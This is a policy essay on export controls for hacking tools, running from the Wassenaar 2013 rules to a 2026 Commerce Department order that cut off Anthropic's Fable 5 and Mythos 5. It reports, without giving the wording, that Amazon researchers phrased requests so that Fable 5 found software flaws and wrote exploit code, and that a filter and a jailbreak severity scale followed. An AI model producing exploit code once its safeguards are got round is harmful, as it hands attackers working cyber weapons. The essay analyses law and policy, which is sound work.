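- Systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. The server from which police direct the spyware on a suspect's phone is an example.
- Technology, meaning technical knowledge, required to develop intrusion software.

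The first item fits the spyware trade fairly well, though it also covers commercial tools for hired testers. The second caused more trouble, because knowledge of how to develop intrusion software includes both a spyware company's design notes and a researcher's explanation of how to exploit a flaw. Published information was exempt, so a researcher could post a zero-day publicly without a licence, but might need one to explain it privately to the foreign company that could fix it.

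The EU adopted the new controls in October 2014. Export Law Blog (2015) called the definition overbroad and speculated that this was why the United States was taking longer to adopt them.

### The American proposal of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed the US version in May 2015. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for products that included or supported zero-day exploits. Many of these products had previously fallen under encryption rules that let companies export without asking each time. Steptoe pointed out that the proposal would remove that exception and most others.

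The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would cover only the knowledge needed to build a reliable exploit, not a plain description of a flaw. Researchers answered that a useful report often contains both. The developers of PHP, for instance, debated a known flaw for two years until somebody showed them a working exploit.

Large companies also objected because their security teams work across many countries, and US law treats sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign colleague in an American office as an export to that colleague's home country. Google warned that it would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, and that criminals would not apply for them.

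The spyware problem was also real. Hacking Team's leaked files, which included an invoice to Sudan, appeared about two weeks before the comment deadline. But the proposal would have delayed a lot of repair work to catch a few companies. BIS never put it into force, and the US government went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text.

### The exemptions and the rule of 2021

In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. Disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The members also narrowed the control on systems and software by substituting "command and control" for the wording about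 operating and communicating with intrusion software.

The United States published its own rule in October 2021. According to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), the aim was to curtail exports of hacking tools to China, Russia and other countries that might use them maliciously. BIS kept the 2017 exemptions and added a general permission called License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. An exporter who meets its conditions can send controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. ACE does not cover:

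- anyone in a few heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea
- most government users in a longer list of countries, which includes China and Russia
- most private users in China, Russia and some other countries, although it makes exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks
- anyone the exporter knows, or has reason to know, will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

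Suppose a researcher finds a zero-day in a database made by a German company and writes unpublished notes on how to build a reliable exploit for it. The researcher sends the notes to the company and to a friend in Germany who studies similar flaws but has no part in the repair.

| Version of the rules | Notes sent to the German company | Notes sent to the friend |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 text, in a country that had adopted it | Licence probably needed | Licence probably needed |
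| US proposal of 2015 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 2017 text | Free, because the company will fix the flaw | Licence probably needed |
| US rule of 2021 | Free for the same reason | Allowed under ACE |

ACE would not apply if the friend worked for the Chinese government, or if the researcher knew that the friend planned to sell the exploit to thieves.

Exporters found the new rule hard to use. BIS said ACE covered most destinations, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022), but the law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called it "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of exports. Both descriptions can be right, because even for a covered destination the exporter has to find out who the user is, whether a government employs them and what they intend to do. BIS delayed the rule until March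 2022 and changed parts of ACE that May in response to comments, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

There is little evidence that any of these rules changed behaviour. In security research, HP withdrew from running a phone-hacking contest in Japan in 2015 because licences were hard to get. The 2013 controls required Hacking Team to have an export licence, which allowed Italy to withdraw the company's general licence. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware company FinFisher with selling to Turkey without a licence, though the company had already collapsed. These cases show that licensing gives officials rules to enforce, but they don't show how many sales it prevented. Licensing's effect also depends on what the licensing government wants. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but its defence ministry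 licensed every export of Pegasus, including those to governments that spied on journalists.

### Eighteen days in June

The order against Anthropic did not use the intrusion-software rules. The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed letter", which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a named item. The main events were:

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.
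- 12 June: at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so within hours it turned off both models for everyone.
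- 26 June: a second letter allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under control. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports.
- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

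The trigger was a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found a way to word requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said the government had offered only verbal evidence.

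The letter does not settle the matter. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The officials gave no evidence that this was likely. The executive order of 2 June had promised a testing process for such questions, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Commerce acted before that process could have begun.

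### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on a statute and a regulation. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

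The first ground may require more than a letter. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they said the 2018 Act requires before Commerce identifies a technology as "emerging". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that is-informed letters did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Even if that is true of such letters in general, this law may have required an extra step.

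The second ground is relevant to the danger, but it is a weaker basis for an order this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that a model able to write exploits could plausibly help a foreign intelligence service. But the regulation concerns particular countries and users, and the law firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. It would be a poor reason to deny Fable 5 to someone with no link to intelligence work, such as a dentist in Toronto.

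Is-informed letters usually have much narrower targets. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, and that public rules often follow.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if Commerce is allowed to control the models, it must also show that Anthropic was exporting them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it.

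Weights are the easiest case, because sending the files abroad is plainly exporting technology. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its own servers, so a control on them would apply only to foreign employees who work with the files, and some of those employees might be needed to repair the safeguards.

Remote access to a model is much harder to call an export. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives its source code or underlying technology. Companies have relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. A user in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a question gets text back, much as a customer of an online accounting service gets a tax calculation.

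To cover users inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the "deemed exports" rule, which had worried Google in 2015. That rule applies only when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, and the dispute is over what "release" means. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

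The Commerce Department could reply that distillation lets a foreign competitor copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has complained about this itself, so it would find the danger hard to dismiss.

Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which they mostly can't. An expert can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from object code, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model a release. Distillation also takes a huge number of requests, so it is a much better reason to limit bulk use than to ban a single question.

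The third possibility is to control the model's answers. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks some of a model's answers arguably qualify. If Anthropic's Mythos 5 explained to a user abroad how to build new spyware, the explanation could be controlled technology under the 2021 rule on hacking tools. If the model explained a flaw to the foreign programmer responsible for fixing it, the exemption for disclosure might apply.

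But Lutnick's first letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. Controlling answers one by one would also be very difficult. Just Security observes that lawmakers designed these rules for separate transfers of fixed information between parties who know each other, while a model writes new text for millions of people it can't identify. Before each reply, Anthropic would have to judge what the text enables, who will read it and which exemption applies.

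Commerce had few better options. The Treasury's sanctions already bar some cloud services to Russia, but the law behind them exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Commerce could have put AI models on its published control list. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category for new technology, with stated technical thresholds, so that every developer would know what worries the government. Listing models would have taken longer than sending a letter, but it would have treated all companies alike.

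### The court, Congress and the November rule

No court ruled on whether the government had the power it claimed. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion called the model integral to its product and said the government had exceeded its powers under the export and sanctions laws. Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers as saying the suit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government could claim the same power again, and the next company would have no ruling to rely on.

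Congress had begun to address the gap before the letter. In January the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. Its sponsor wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting the advanced American chips they can't buy, and said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Lawler's *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026)). The Senate had not acted on the bill when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, so Commerce was using a power that the House evidently thought the department lacked.

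The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would leave some objections unresolved. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, and would have to keep two committees of Congress informed about planned rules, but the committees could not block a rule. The bill also covers any foreign person who connects from somewhere other than where the item is. A Canadian in Boston who used a server in Virginia would be covered, so sorting users by nationality would still be difficult.

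In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule, which took effect on the 19th, requires a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also deletes the control category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

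BIS therefore applied the new control to a physical object that crosses a border, so it did not have to argue that remote use is an export. The rule does not restrict who may use Claude or GPT-6 Cyber. It could still affect the spread of hacking ability, because Chinese developers that rent computing power abroad may find it harder to train their next models.

### What the letter achieved

Supporters of the order can point to quick results. Anthropic worked with officials to train a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The rating would depend on how much ability a jailbreak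 adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could learn the method. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act before the letter, a request alone might not have produced any of this.

It is less clear how much the new filter improved safety. Anthropic tested other models on the same task, and all of them could write the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. An attacker blocked from getting the code from Fable 5 could therefore get it from another model. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, but officials have not published any evidence against it. The company says government testers examined the safeguards from before and after the change and judged both extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks more harmless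 programming requests than the old one.

The order also had a lasting effect on other companies. Asked what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Critics mostly object to the method. A security researcher quoted in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said that Amazon's team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI", and called the order a self-inflicted harm to national defence. War on the Rocks argues that even if the government had its facts right, it had no trusted, standard process for testing the claim and choosing a proportionate remedy.

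The order was much broader than the alleged problem, which was a fault in Fable 5's safeguards. It also covered Mythos 5, whose few users had access to a less restricted model by design, so a jailbreak would matter little to them. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to add a filter to Fable 5, or to suspend it for a week while testers examined it, without affecting the Glasswing partners.

### Allies without notice

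Defenders in allied countries had no part in the dispute, but Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users there lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Anthropic described the group approved under the 26 June exemption as US organisations, so the exemption did not help most of these defenders. Four days later the controls were gone, but the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over which foreign defenders got the model even when it no longer needed a licence.

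The immediate damage was probably modest. Both models had been out for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on them, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The damage to trust may last longer. CEPA reports that the episode angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. A German hospital network that plans its defences around an American model now has to consider that it could suddenly lose access, with no explanation or published criteria.

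Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries in this position to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models in reserve. A guarantee might give an ally's power companies and hospitals 30 days' notice before access ends, or let them keep their access while the American government argues with the developer. The American government could offer this with little effort, because the annex of 26 June showed that it can already name trusted organisations.

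### Why nationality is a poor test

Export law sorts people by citizenship and residence because goods used to be shipped to a particular place, and the destination was a good indication of who would use them. A company that hosts a model sees an e-mail address, a payment card and an internet connection. None of these shows whether the user is a US citizen, and a spy can fake all three. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned AI companies and their customers that they might now need controls based on users' nationality.

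Companies that vet their customers could check nationality more easily, since they already ask for identity documents. But Anthropic checks only the passport of the person who owns a testing firm's account, not those of the up to 75 colleagues who share it. Even a perfect nationality check wouldn't show whether someone would misuse the model. If the firm testing the dental booking program employed a British engineer in Ohio, the control would cut off the engineer but let an American extortionist keep using the model.

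Commerce seems to have recognised this. Its letter of 26 June approved organisations and covered all their foreign employees, and the chip rule of November depends on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters. Sellers can apply both tests more easily and learn more from them about who controls the work. License Exception ACE also depends on what the user intends to do. A published rule for hosted cyber models could work similarly. It could give general permission for most countries, bar the military and intelligence services of a few, and require sellers to refuse anyone they have reason to think will attack without authorisation. Sellers would find such a rule as fiddly as exporters found ACE, but those with vetting programmes already collect much of the information they would need to comply.

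No version of these controls covers a model whose weights anyone can download. American export rules generally exempt published software, for the same reason that the 2013 text exempted published exploits. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. The Commerce Department might be able to stop an American developer before it publishes, but it has no such power over Z.ai or Moonshot.
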